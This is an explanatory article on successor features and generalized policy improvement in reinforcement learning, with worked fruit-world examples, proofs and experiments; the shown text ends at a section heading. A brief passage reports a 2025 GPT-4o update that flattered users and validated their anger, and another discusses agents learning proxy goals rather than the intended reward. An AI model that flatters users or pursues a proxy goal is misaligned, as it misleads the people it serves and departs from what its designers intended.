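# Successor features, and what agents learn when reward weights change

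## The setting: a fixed world and a changing reward

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The technique is designed for cases where the reward changes but the world does not. The agent keeps its predictions about the world separate from a short list of numbers for how much each thing is worth, so when the reward changes, only the list has to change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues named the technique in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and built it on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan had proposed in 1993. The setting also matters for agents with quite different designs, including language models, because it raises the question of what an agent has learned to pursue after training on one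 reward and then on another.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes.

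An agent is at a junction with three exits. Each exit leads to a room with fruit in it, and the run ends after the agent visits one room.

| Move at the junction | Fruit on the way | Room | What the agent can take there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 apple | A | half an apple, or 1 berry |
| Right | none | B | 2 berries |
| Down | none | C | 1.3 apples, or 1.3 berries, or a basket with 1.2 of each |

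This world is deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table specifies the dynamics but not how much reward the fruit gives.

To fill that gap one needs features and reward weights. A feature, φ, is a measurable property of a step in the environment. Here there are two, the apples picked up and the berries picked up, so going Left has features (1, 0) and taking the basket has features (1.2, 1.2). The reward weights, w, are the numbers for how much each feature is worth. The reward for a step is the weighted sum

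r = φ·w = (apples × apple weight) + (berries × berry weight).

An apple-lover has weights (1, 0) and a berry-lover has (0, 1). An agent that would give something up to avoid berries has a negative second weight. A task is one choice of weights in an environment with fixed dynamics, so the apple-lover and the berry-lover face different tasks in the same world.

Any single reward can be written exactly as a weighted sum of features because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, a designer can always make the reward itself one of the features. This is little help with the next reward. The weighted sum becomes a restriction when the features stay fixed while the weights vary. The possible rewards are then the span of the features, meaning everything one can write as a weighted sum of them, and many rewards lie outside it. With apples and berries as the features, no choice of weights gives a bonus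 for walking into room C, because the step Down has features (0, 0) and earns nothing under any weights. Nor can any choice of weights make berries worth less after the first one.

The agent aims to maximize its expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The action value, Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. The fruit world has only two steps, so discounting just means multiplying the reward for whatever the agent takes in the room by 0.9.

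For the apple-lover, Left brings one apple at once and half an apple a step later, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. Down brings nothing at first and then 1.3 apples, which is worth 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. Right is worth 0, so the apple-lover goes Left. For the berry-lover, Left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, Down is again worth 1.17, and Right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the berry-lover goes Right. Neither takes the basket, which is the second-best item in room C for both of them.

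Those figures assume the best choice in every room, which is easy to read off the table. In larger worlds an agent has to find the best choices in stages, and the classical method alternates two operations. Policy evaluation computes the action values of the agent's current policy. Policy improvement then switches, in each state, to the action with the highest value. Suppose the apple-lover starts with a bad policy that goes Down and takes berries wherever there are any. Evaluation gives 0 for Down, 0 for Right and 1 for Left, which earns the apple on the way but nothing in room A, where this policy takes a berry. The half apple in room A is worth 0.5, and the apples in room C are worth 1.3. Improvement therefore changes the choice at the junction and in both rooms. A second evaluation gives 1.45 for Left, 0 for Down and 1.17 for Right. No switch now raises any value, so the policy is optimal.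 Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that a round of evaluation and improvement never leaves the agent worse off.

The method is practical because action values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected reward for the step plus γ times the value of the next action. An agent can therefore use each estimate to correct the one before it as it goes. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work in AI and neuroscience, describes how an agent can learn action values this way from experience alone, with no model of how the world works.

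Values learned this way can become wrong when the reward changes. If the weights switch from apples to berries, the rooms stay the same and Left still yields an apple, but the stored value for Left should change from 1.45 to 0.9, and the value for Right from 0 to 1.8. The value for Down stays at 1.17 only because room C holds as many berries as apples. Each stored value combines the rewards of all later steps into one number, so a change to the reward in one place affects values elsewhere, and, as Carvalho and colleagues note, the agent may need extensive new learning to update them. An agent with a full model of its environment would change the reward and plan again, but such models are hard to learn and slow to use. Successor features are an intermediate approach between storing values and learning a full model.

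Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, make the same point with the example of a commuter. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. With a weight of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, the route is worth −3. When the commuter is hungry, food also gets a weight of 1, and the same route is worth 2. An agent can't learn a separate set of values for every possible set of preferences, because there are infinitely many sets of preferences.

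### Hunger, reweighted objectives and successive graders

Animals' reward weights change too. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, model an animal's subjective reward as the physical rewards on offer multiplied by a vector of motivations such as thirst and hunger, which correspond to φ and w. In their simplest example, salt has a weight of −1 because rats normally avoid very salty food, but on a low-sodium diet the weight becomes +1 and the same food attracts them. The brain data fit this at least roughly. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, sodium-starved rats had neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in motivation, that came to respond to a cue for salt as they did to a cue for sugar. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, reports neurons in the monkey hypothalamus that responded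 to food only when the animal was hungry. Unlike the fruit-world weights, which stay fixed for a whole run, an animal's weights change while it is acting, and eating is one of the things that changes them.

Designers of AI systems also change the weights, sometimes with unintended consequences. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the behavior that training produces. The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal,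 which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of any one weight.

The linear formula applies almost literally to rubric-based training, where a judge, often another language model, scores each answer against a list of written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight, so the scores correspond to features. The match is imperfect because many systems use a new list of criteria for each prompt, which changes the features along with the weights.

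Some systems also rewrite the list during training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write video scripts and looked for criteria on which every sampled script already had full marks. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every score, so it gives the model nothing to learn from. Their method replaced it with a check for a flaw that still separated the scripts, and the results beat training on fixed rubrics by an average of 3.82 points out of 100. This is like keeping a single list of every criterion ever used and moving weight from one entry to another. The model never sees the rubric, and meeting a criterion is no longer rewarded once it has been removed. Tian and colleagues nevertheless found that the scripts went on largely satisfying the earlier requirements. This may be because the model had come to aim at those requirements, or because nothing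 in the later training happened to push it away from them.

On a larger scale, developers train models in stages with a different grader for each. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. A learned reward model scored the first stage, while fixed rules checked the answers in mathematics. Later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained a model in reasoning, then in work as an agent, then more generally, using distillation across the stages (training the current model to match earlier ones) to keep it from forgetting. The company Reflection avoided part of the problem by training separate experts and then merging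 them by distillation, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This evidence on forgetting concerns skills, and a model can keep a skill without keeping any preference for using it. The prompts also change from stage to stage, so the world is not fixed, unlike in the fruit example.

### Proxies and two questions

An agent can come out of training pursuing something other than its reward. A proxy is something a trained agent pursues that went with reward in training but is not the reward. (Engineers also use the word for a measurement that stands in for what they care about, as OpenAI does for its test scores. That is a different idea.)

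The fruit world shows how a proxy could go unnoticed. When an agent is trained on apple weights alone, every run that earns the full 1.45 passes through room A. An agent that pursues apples therefore earns exactly as much as one that pursues room A and takes the best-paid fruit there. When the weights switch to berries and the agent is given the new weights, an agent that pursues the reward goes Right and earns 1.8. One that pursues room A goes Left, takes the berry and earns 0.9. One that still pursues apples goes Left, takes the half apple and earns nothing.

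This test depends on the agent receiving the new weights. A policy with no input for them and no chance to learn would also keep going Left, but that would be evidence of missing information more than of a goal. The language model that never sees its rubric also lacks this information, until further training changes it.

One question is whether training across many rewards leaves stable proxies built on the features those rewards share. If apples were rewarded in nearly every task, an agent might keep seeking them after their weight fell to zero. But it is about as easy to imagine that so much variety would teach the agent to rely only on the current weights.

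The other question is where a trained agent would store its goal. In an agent with successor features, the obvious candidate is the list of weights. An apple-lover that stores only action values has 1.45, 0 and 1.17 at the junction. None of these numbers is the worth of an apple, because the agent's preference is spread across all of them and mixed with facts about which room lies where. A neural network that outputs actions directly may not even hold the action values in a recognizable form.

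Watching the agent will not settle the matter either. With the apple weight fixed at 1 and a berry weight of b, the basket in room C is worth 0.9 × 1.2 × (1 + b) from the junction. This exceeds the 1.45 for Left only when b is above about 0.34. Below that point, the agent goes Left and takes the half apple every time, whether it is indifferent to berries, mildly likes them or dislikes them.

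## Successor features: predicted features times reward weights

An agent can store sums of predicted events instead of sums of rewards, and factor in what each event is worth only when it has to choose. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) did this with visits to states. Dayan wanted agents to generalize better by treating two states as similar when similar states follow them.

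### The successor representation

Dayan's successor representation is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ when the agent starts in s and follows a policy π. A visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on.

Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under π. Then P² holds the two-step probabilities, P³ the three-step ones, and

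M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where the identity matrix I counts the current state. To check the inverse, multiply the series by I − γP. The terms cancel in pairs and only I remains. (Some authors, including Carvalho and colleagues, start counting one step later, which turns the formula into P(I − γP)⁻¹.)

In the fruit world, the apple-lover goes from the junction to room A, where the run ends. Its row for the junction therefore has 1 for the junction, 0.9 for room A and 0 for the other rooms. It collects a reward of 1 on the step out of the junction and 0.5 in room A, so the value of the junction is 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, as before.

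Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the table's entries as scaled probabilities. If a run continues with probability γ after every step and otherwise ends, then (1 − γ)M(s, s′) is the probability that the agent is in s′ when the run ends. They also point out that the inverse can be undone to recover P from an exact M, so in a small world the table keeps all the information about where the policy leads.

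Successor features are specific to one policy, though. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the entry for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one.

### From visits to features

A table with a column for every state is hopeless for a robot with a camera. Barreto and colleagues replaced the visits with features. The result follows from the definition of the return, writing φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features of successive steps:

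Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

The derivation replaces each reward with φ·w and then takes w outside the expectation, which works because w is the same at every step. The remaining expectation is ψ, the successor features. This is the expected discounted sum of future features after taking action a in state s and then following π, with one entry per feature. For the apple-lover, ψ for Left is (1.45, 0), meaning 1.45 discounted apples and no berries.

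Successor features also obey a Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))],

where φ belongs to the current step and s′ is the next state. This is the usual equation for action values with features in the place of rewards. In effect the agent learns one set of action values for a world where only apples count and another for a world where only berries count. Any algorithm that can evaluate a policy from experience can therefore learn ψ, except that its error at each step is now a list of numbers.

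We get Dayan's case back if we give every state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise (called one-hot coding). Then ψ counts discounted future visits to each pair, and w lists the reward for each pair. The fruit world has nine pairs, three moves at the junction and six choices in the rooms, so the full table has 81 numbers. These features can express any reward on those nine pairs, including the bonus for walking into room C that apples and berries could not express. The two fruit features need only 18 numbers. Barreto and colleagues observe that if only a few transitions ever carry a reward, features for the others are unnecessary.

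### A policy left over from an old reward

Suppose an agent has learned ψ for the apple-lover's policy and the berry-lover's policy, and the weights then change to (1, 1), so that an apple is worth the same as a berry.

| Move at the junction | ψ, apple policy | ψ, berry policy | Value at (1, 1), apple policy | Value at (1, 1), berry policy | Best possible at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1.45, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
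| Right | (0, 1.8) | (0, 1.8) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Down | (1.17, 0) | (0, 1.17) | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.16 |

The agent computes the new values by multiplying its predicted features by the new reward weights and adding the results, with no new experience. These values are correct for the old policies. But the best plan is to go Down and take the basket, which earns 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, and neither old policy does that. If the agent picks the move with the highest value under the apple policy, it goes Right and earns 1.8. If it uses the berry policy's values instead, it goes Left and earns 1.9.

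If the same agent started in room C, it would take the basket. The choice there is the last step of the run, so ψ for the basket is (1.2, 1.2) under any policy, and 2.4 is more than 1.3. But at the junction, the prediction for Down is still based on the agent's old choice in room C. The agent has to relearn ψ with the new choice, which gives (1.08, 1.08) for Down, before it can find the best route. Combining several old policies, the subject of the next section, would not help here because none of them takes the basket.

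The main limit of the method is that ψ depends on the policy π, which some reward produced, even though the weights w don't appear in ψ's definition. Someone who found the apple policy's ψ without its weights could still guess that the reward favored apples, because the prediction for Down is (1.17, 0) even though room C offered just as many berries. This complicates the idea that such an agent keeps its goal in the list of weights, since erasing the list would leave a trace of the old goal in the predictions.

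In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) showed this with two small worlds that differ only in the rewards for two transitions. The difference changes the best action in one state and also changes ψ in the state before it, where the best action is the same in both worlds. They concluded that successor features learned for one optimal policy do not carry over to another, and can only give the agent a better starting point for learning.

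Their experiments show that the head start can be large. An agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal that moved to a different corner every 100 episodes. With successor features, its episodes averaged 34.5 steps, compared with 99.5 for a similar agent that learned action values directly. Both agents went back to random exploration after each move. In another run, the researchers replaced this reset with a fixed 30% rate of random actions. The agent with successor features then learned the first goal but ran into the 200-step limit when the goal moved. It did well again only when a goal like the first one returned.

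One response is to accept that ψ describes a single policy and to choose that policy deliberately. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, use a random walk. Their features are eigenvectors of the walk's transition matrix, which are patterns over the state-action pairs that one step of the walk only rescales, each by its own factor λ. The expected feature k steps ahead is then λᵏφ, and the discounted sum is simply

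ψ = φ / (1 − γλ).

The agent only has the reward weights w left to learn. It then takes whichever action has the highest value under the random walk. In a deterministic world with a single rewarded goal, this is provably enough to reach the goal from anywhere the random walk could reach it.

The guarantee does not hold when there are penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse whose only way to a piece of cheese is a narrow corridor between walls of lava. The mouse could walk through safely, but a random walker would probably step into the lava first. The corridor therefore has a negative value, and the mouse stays away from it. The fruit world has a milder version of this problem. At weights (1, 1), an agent that chooses at random in the rooms gets 1.675 from Left, 1.8 from Right and 1.5 from Down, so an agent that acts on those values also misses the basket.

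### What the agent has to relearn

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several kinds of agent in mazes. They changed one thing at a time, using tests like those psychologists give to animals and people.

In a test of reward change, the agent explored a maze at random, then repeatedly started on one square and learned that it held a reward. An agent with a successor representation could immediately take the shortest path there. A model-free agent, which stores only values, had learned nothing about the route. In a test of changed dynamics, a barrier blocked the agent's usual path, and the agent encountered it only from the neighboring square. That square's row of M changed, but the rows further back still predicted a clear passage, so the agent walked up to the barrier instead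 of taking the detour. In the last test, which resembles the basket problem, the agent practiced its routes to one reward, and then a larger one appeared in a part of the maze that those routes avoided. The agent learned what the new reward was worth but still headed for the smaller one, because M predicted no visits to the larger.

So the successor representation let the agent adapt to a new reward after random exploration, but not after the agent had settled into a routine. Part of this apparent flexibility comes from learning the predictions under a policy that visited the whole environment.

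Russek and colleagues tried two fixes. An agent that stores one-step transitions and recomputes M = (I − γP)⁻¹ before each decision got around the barrier but still missed the larger reward, because P includes the old policy's choices. An agent that replays remembered steps between decisions, each time updating its predictions as if it would next take the best action under the new weights, passed all three tests, using 10,000 replayed steps for the last one. Without enough replay, it passed only the test of reward change.

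| What changes | Stored action values | Successor features | Full model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Relearn the values | Change w, which at once gives the old policy's new values | Change the reward and plan again |
| Dynamics | Relearn the values | Relearn ψ wherever the change affects the future | Correct the changed transitions and plan again |
| Policy | Relearn the values | Keep w and relearn ψ | Keep the model and evaluate the new policy |

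Successor features thus resemble model-free learning in that the agent learns long-run predictions for one policy from experience, and model-based learning in that it keeps the rewards separate. Lehnert and Littman make this comparison more precise by distinguishing two kinds of compressed state description. A value-predictive description can predict the values of a particular policy, while a reward-predictive one can predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions, and so does not depend on a policy. In their example, an agent in a 3 × 3 grid gets a reward for entering the right-hand column, so it can predict the rewards from any series of moves by knowing only which column it is in. They show that a version of successor features can learn reward-predictive descriptions, provided that transitions between the compressed states match those in the original environment. Such a description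 can stay useful when the dynamics change as well as the reward, although the agent still has to work out a new policy over the smaller set of compressed states.

In another approach, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) give the dynamics their own weights. *Robust Successor Features* describes every transition probability as a weighted sum of known patterns, much as every reward is a weighted sum of features, so an agent can change either set of weights. On unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics in a grid world, their method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, against 86.7% for an earlier network designed only for changes of reward. The method still has a form of the same difficulty, because when the agent reuses predictions it learned under other dynamics, it accounts for the new dynamics exactly only in the first step, and later steps still follow the old ones.

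### Learning the features too

So far the agent has had its features from the start. A designer can supply them when the world consists of apples and berries, but an agent that works from images usually has to learn φ along with ψ and w. The obvious method uses two errors. For the weights, the agent reduces (r − φ·w)², which is ordinary regression on the rewards it receives. For the successor features it reduces the gap between the two sides of their Bellman equation,

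‖φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖².

This works when φ is fixed. If training can also adjust φ to reduce the second error, it can bring that error to zero by making φ and ψ constant across all states, with φ = (1 − γ)ψ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a feature that is always 1 and a successor feature that is always 10 give an error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The predictions are perfect, but the features are useless because they no longer distinguish between states. Researchers call this representation collapse. Ordinary value learning avoids it because the rewards come from the environment, whereas here the network produces the features it has to predict.

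*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and also reports the collapse in an experiment. As an agent trained on images of a two-room grid, its successor features for different inputs came to point in almost the same direction, and it performed poorly. The regression on rewards does little to prevent this when nearly every reward is zero. Constant features predict the same reward everywhere, and if they are close to zero, nearly all of those predictions are correct.

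To keep φ from becoming constant, one of the first deep-learning methods, from 2016, added a reconstruction error, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. A second network has to rebuild the state from φ, which it cannot do if φ is the same for every state. But the features must then encode even the parts of the image that don't matter for reward. Other researchers pushed the features to be orthogonal to one another, or trained them before the task began. Chua and colleagues argue that these additions require extra computation and can interfere with learning the task.

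Their own method drops the vector error. A single encoder network processes the image, and its output, rescaled to length 1, serves as φ. Further layers combine the encoder's output with w to produce ψ. Two errors drive the learning:

- The reward error, (r − φ·w)², adjusts only w. A "stop-gradient" keeps it from changing φ.
- The value error, (r + γ max ψ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w)², adjusts ψ and the encoder, and through the encoder φ. The maximum is over the next actions a′.

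The value error is the error agents use to learn action values directly, with ψ·w in place of Q. It includes the actual reward, so constant features no longer reduce it to zero.

Chua and colleagues argue that reducing these two errors also reduces the original vector error. For any one set of weights, however, the value error depends on ψ only through the product ψ·w. In the fruit world at weights (1, 1), a correct ψ of (1, 0.9) for Left and an incorrect one of (1.9, 0) both give 1.9. An agent could therefore have accurate values even if some entries of ψ are poor forecasts of their features. As a partial check, the researchers trained a decoder to recover the exact successor representation of a grid world from the learned ψ. Its error was low whether the agent saw the whole grid or only the view from its own position. The learned ψ therefore contains information about where the policy leads,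 though a decoder can extract information that the agent never uses.

The researchers tested the method on images from 2D grids, a 3D world of four rooms and simulated robots. In the grids and rooms, the agent alternated between two tasks, doing each one twice. Its memory of past experience was emptied at every switch to make the change harder. The method matched or outperformed both a standard value-learning agent and the other ways of learning successor features. It also learned better under noise. When the floor was slippery enough to replace at least 30% of actions with random ones, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task properly. Removing the stop-gradient made learning worse.

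In a follow-up, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) let the dynamics drift during training, for instance by varying the mass of a simulated robot. They linked the parameters that produce ψ to a chain of copies, each changing more slowly than the last, that pull the parameters back toward earlier settings. This worked better than applying the same method to stored action values under moderate and severe drift, but worse under mild drift.

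Changes of goal remain difficult for the 2024 method. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues ran it on a small grid from the original tests, with two alternating goals, and both it and the standard value-learning agent lost most of their return every time the goal moved. Returns for their own agents, whose features were fixed by the random walk, dropped only briefly. The comparison is uneven, because one of their agents started with a complete description of the dynamics and the other was told which square it was in, while the 2024 method and the standard agent worked from images. The method's design may also explain its drop. Its value error prevents collapse by letting the reward shape the features, so when the goal moves, the network may have to change φ and ψ as well as w.

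## Generalized policy improvement: reusing old policies for a new reward

An agent trained on several rewards can keep several policies, each with its own successor features. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is a rule for using all of these policies when the reward changes again. It extends Bellman's policy improvement from one policy to a set. Barreto and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as successor features.

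### The rule and its guarantee

The agent stores policies π₁, …, πₙ and their successor features ψ₁, …, ψₙ. When it receives new reward weights w, it chooses its action in each state by

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w.

For each action, the agent works out the value of taking it and then following each of the old policies. It takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It repeats this at every step, so the policy that gives the highest value can change.

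Suppose the agent is in the fruit world with weights (1, 1) and has stored the apple and berry policies. At the junction, the highest value is 1.9, which the berry policy gives for Left, so the agent goes Left and picks up an apple. In room A the berry is worth 1 and the half apple 0.5, so it takes the berry and earns 1.9 in all. Starting at the junction, the apple policy would have gone Left and taken the half apple, earning 1.45, and the berry policy would have gone Right, earning 1.8, so neither would have gone Left and then taken the berry.

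In this example, the agent would find the same route using the berry policy's values alone, because at (1, 1) they are never lower than the apple policy's. GPI only removes the need to know which policy to use. In larger worlds, different policies often have the highest values in different states, and then, as Barreto and colleagues point out, GPI does strictly better than every policy in the set.

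Their theorem covers stored values that are only approximate. If no stored value is off by more than ε, then for every state and action

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

where Q is the true value of the GPI policy and Qᵢ that of the old policy πᵢ, all under the new reward.

The proof is short when ε is zero. Write Qmax(s, a) for the highest value that any old policy gives. Suppose the agent takes action a, then makes one choice by GPI in the next state s′, and after that follows whichever old policy supplied the highest value there. For every old policy πᵢ,

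r + γE[Qmax(s′, π(s′))] ≥ r + γE[Qmax(s′, πᵢ(s′))] ≥ r + γE[Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] = Qᵢ(s, a).

The first inequality holds because GPI picks the action with the highest Qmax, and the second because Qmax is at least as high as any single policy's value. So one GPI choice followed by an old policy is worth at least Qmax. The same argument applies to two GPI choices, three, and so on. No extra choice can lower the value, so in the limit, following GPI forever is also worth at least Qmax.

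When the agent maximizes estimates with errors of up to ε instead of true values, each step of the argument can lose up to (1 + γ)ε, which adds up to (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) over all later steps. Converting the estimates back to true values adds another ε, for a total of 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, errors of 0.05 allow a loss of up to 1. The bound is the same as for improving a single policy, but when the agent takes a maximum over many policies, one overestimated value can decide the action. Barreto and colleagues therefore had their agent keep updating whichever stored policy supplied the maximum. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves GPI unchanged and focuses on how the agent learns its successor features.

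The theorem holds however the agent obtains its values, but the rule is rarely worth using without successor features. The agent would have to relearn every old policy's values under the new reward, and it could spend that effort learning the new task instead. With successor features, it only has to estimate the reward weights w to compute those values.

### How far GPI can fall short

At weights (1, 1), GPI still misses the basket, worth 2.16, because neither old policy takes it. GPI is a single round of policy improvement, and finding the basket would require a second round with newly learned successor features.

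A second theorem limits the loss relative to the best possible policy. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ. If Q* is the optimal value for the new weights w, then

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φmax is the length of the longest feature vector and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The argument compares two tasks whose rewards never differ by more than δ on any step. Their optimal values can then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the value of any fixed policy can change by at most the same amount from one task to the other. Together these give 2δ/(1 − γ) for the loss from using one task's best policy in the other, and δ is at most φmax times the distance between the weights.

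In the fruit world, the longest feature vector comes from the 2 berries in room B, so φmax is 2. The weights (1, 1) are a distance of 1 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With exact values, the bound is 20 × 2 × 1 = 40, while the actual loss is 2.16 − 1.9 = 0.26. Even the worst route earns 1.17, a loss of 0.99, so a bound of 40 rules out no route.

The bound is loose partly because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for infinitely many steps, although this run lasts only two. The bound also allows for the largest possible difference in reward at every step. The proof compares GPI only with the nearest old policy, so the bound leaves out any gain from combining several.

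The bound does establish that the loss shrinks to zero in every state as the new weights approach a stored set. In the fruit world, though, the bound is informative only very close to the old weights. With an apple weight of 1, it excludes the worst routes only while the berry weight is below about 0.035. The actual loss stays at zero until the berry weight reaches 0.34, where the basket first becomes the better choice. Distance can also mislead because changing the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 0) again gives a bound of 40, although doubling the worth of apples doesn't change what the agent should do.

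Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the result to rewards outside the span of the features. Let r be the new reward and r̂ a reward within the span that approximates it. The loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (max |r − r̂| + minⱼ max |r̂ − rⱼ| + ε),

where each inner maximum is over all states and actions. The first term is the part of the reward that the features cannot express, and it vanishes for rewards within the span. Suppose the apple-lover now also gets a bonus of 0.5 for walking into room C. Going Down is worth 0.5 + 1.17 = 1.67, but an agent with only the two fruit features cannot represent the bonus and still goes Left for 1.45. It loses 0.22, and the bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The extension shows that performance declines gradually as rewards move out of the span, though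 again the numbers are far too loose to predict how well an agent will do.

Both results assume that the dynamics stay fixed. Nikulski and colleagues extended the bound to tasks with different dynamics by adding terms that grow with the mismatch and disappear when the dynamics are the same. Both results also assume a single decision maker, and *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) questions whether cooperating agents can each apply GPI separately. An agent's successor features depend on how its teammates behave, so if all of them switch policies at once, each one's predictions may be wrong. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025), however, extends the GPI rule and a similar bound to games in which two opponents take turns.

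### Tests in four rooms, on a robot arm and in a 3D world

We can infer little about typical performance from the bounds, so the case for GPI rests largely on experiments. In the first, Barreto and colleagues put an agent in a two-dimensional space divided into four rooms, with 12 objects of three classes. The agent collected an object by passing over it and ended the episode by reaching a goal in the farthest room, which always earned 1. Every 20,000 steps the researchers drew new rewards for the three classes, each between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent faced 250 tasks in all.

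They compared the agent with two other methods. One was ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values directly and was restarted for each task. The other was a policy-reuse method that sometimes follows an old policy, favoring those that have scored well. The policy-reuse method earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and the agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of the policy-reuse method. The agent had a good approximation of a new task's reward after only 200 steps.

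To measure how much of this came from GPI, the researchers ran the same agent without it, carrying over only the most recent successor features from task to task. That version started ahead of policy reuse but ended at the same level, and only the version with GPI kept its lead. The agent also performed fairly well with imperfect features. Its returns fell gradually when the researchers added objects that never carried a reward, or random noise in the features. However, the agent received a signal whenever the task changed and had enough memory to keep every policy it had learned, advantages that agents in other settings might lack.

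In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm with two joints had to move its tip to a target. The agent trained on 4 of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each. While it was learning to reach one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the 8 it never trained on. The comparison was a network that received the target's coordinates as input.

This is weaker evidence of generalization than it may seem, because the agent's features were its distances to all 12 targets. Throughout training, it therefore learned to predict how close each policy would bring it to the 8 test targets, even though it was never rewarded for reaching them. The result shows that policies for a few goals can be reused for others when a designer knows in advance what those other goals will involve. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this dependence on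 predefined features among the main limitations of the approach, because the features can leave out something a later reward depends on.

In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues repeated the object-collecting test in a harder form. The agent saw a 3D room only through first-person images of 84 × 84 pixels. The room held five objects of each of four types (televisions, balls, hats and balloons), and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and used those rewards as its features. The researchers then tested it on nine new combinations of these rewards, some of which gave negative rewards for certain types.

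One version of the agent learned only the reward weights in the new tasks. It performed well almost immediately, while agents that had to learn a new policy needed many millions of steps to catch up. On some tasks, those agents eventually overtook it. It also did well with negative rewards, which were absent from its training. A second version used GPI from the start but also learned a policy for the new task and added it to its set of policies. It outperformed the others on almost every task.

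The researchers also recorded which policy supplied the chosen action. On tasks with only positive rewards, the second agent soon stopped using its new policy and kept switching between the four old ones. On tasks with negative rewards, the new policy gradually took over. A plausible reason is that the old policies had only learned to fetch objects. Combining them with GPI can prevent a step straight into a bad object, but none of them plans a route around one.

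In a further test, the four training tasks could express only rewards that gave two of the object types the same value. The agent then faced tasks in which those two types had different values. Its performance fell on some of these tasks but held up on most, which fits the gradual decline that the extended bound suggests.

### Which policies to store

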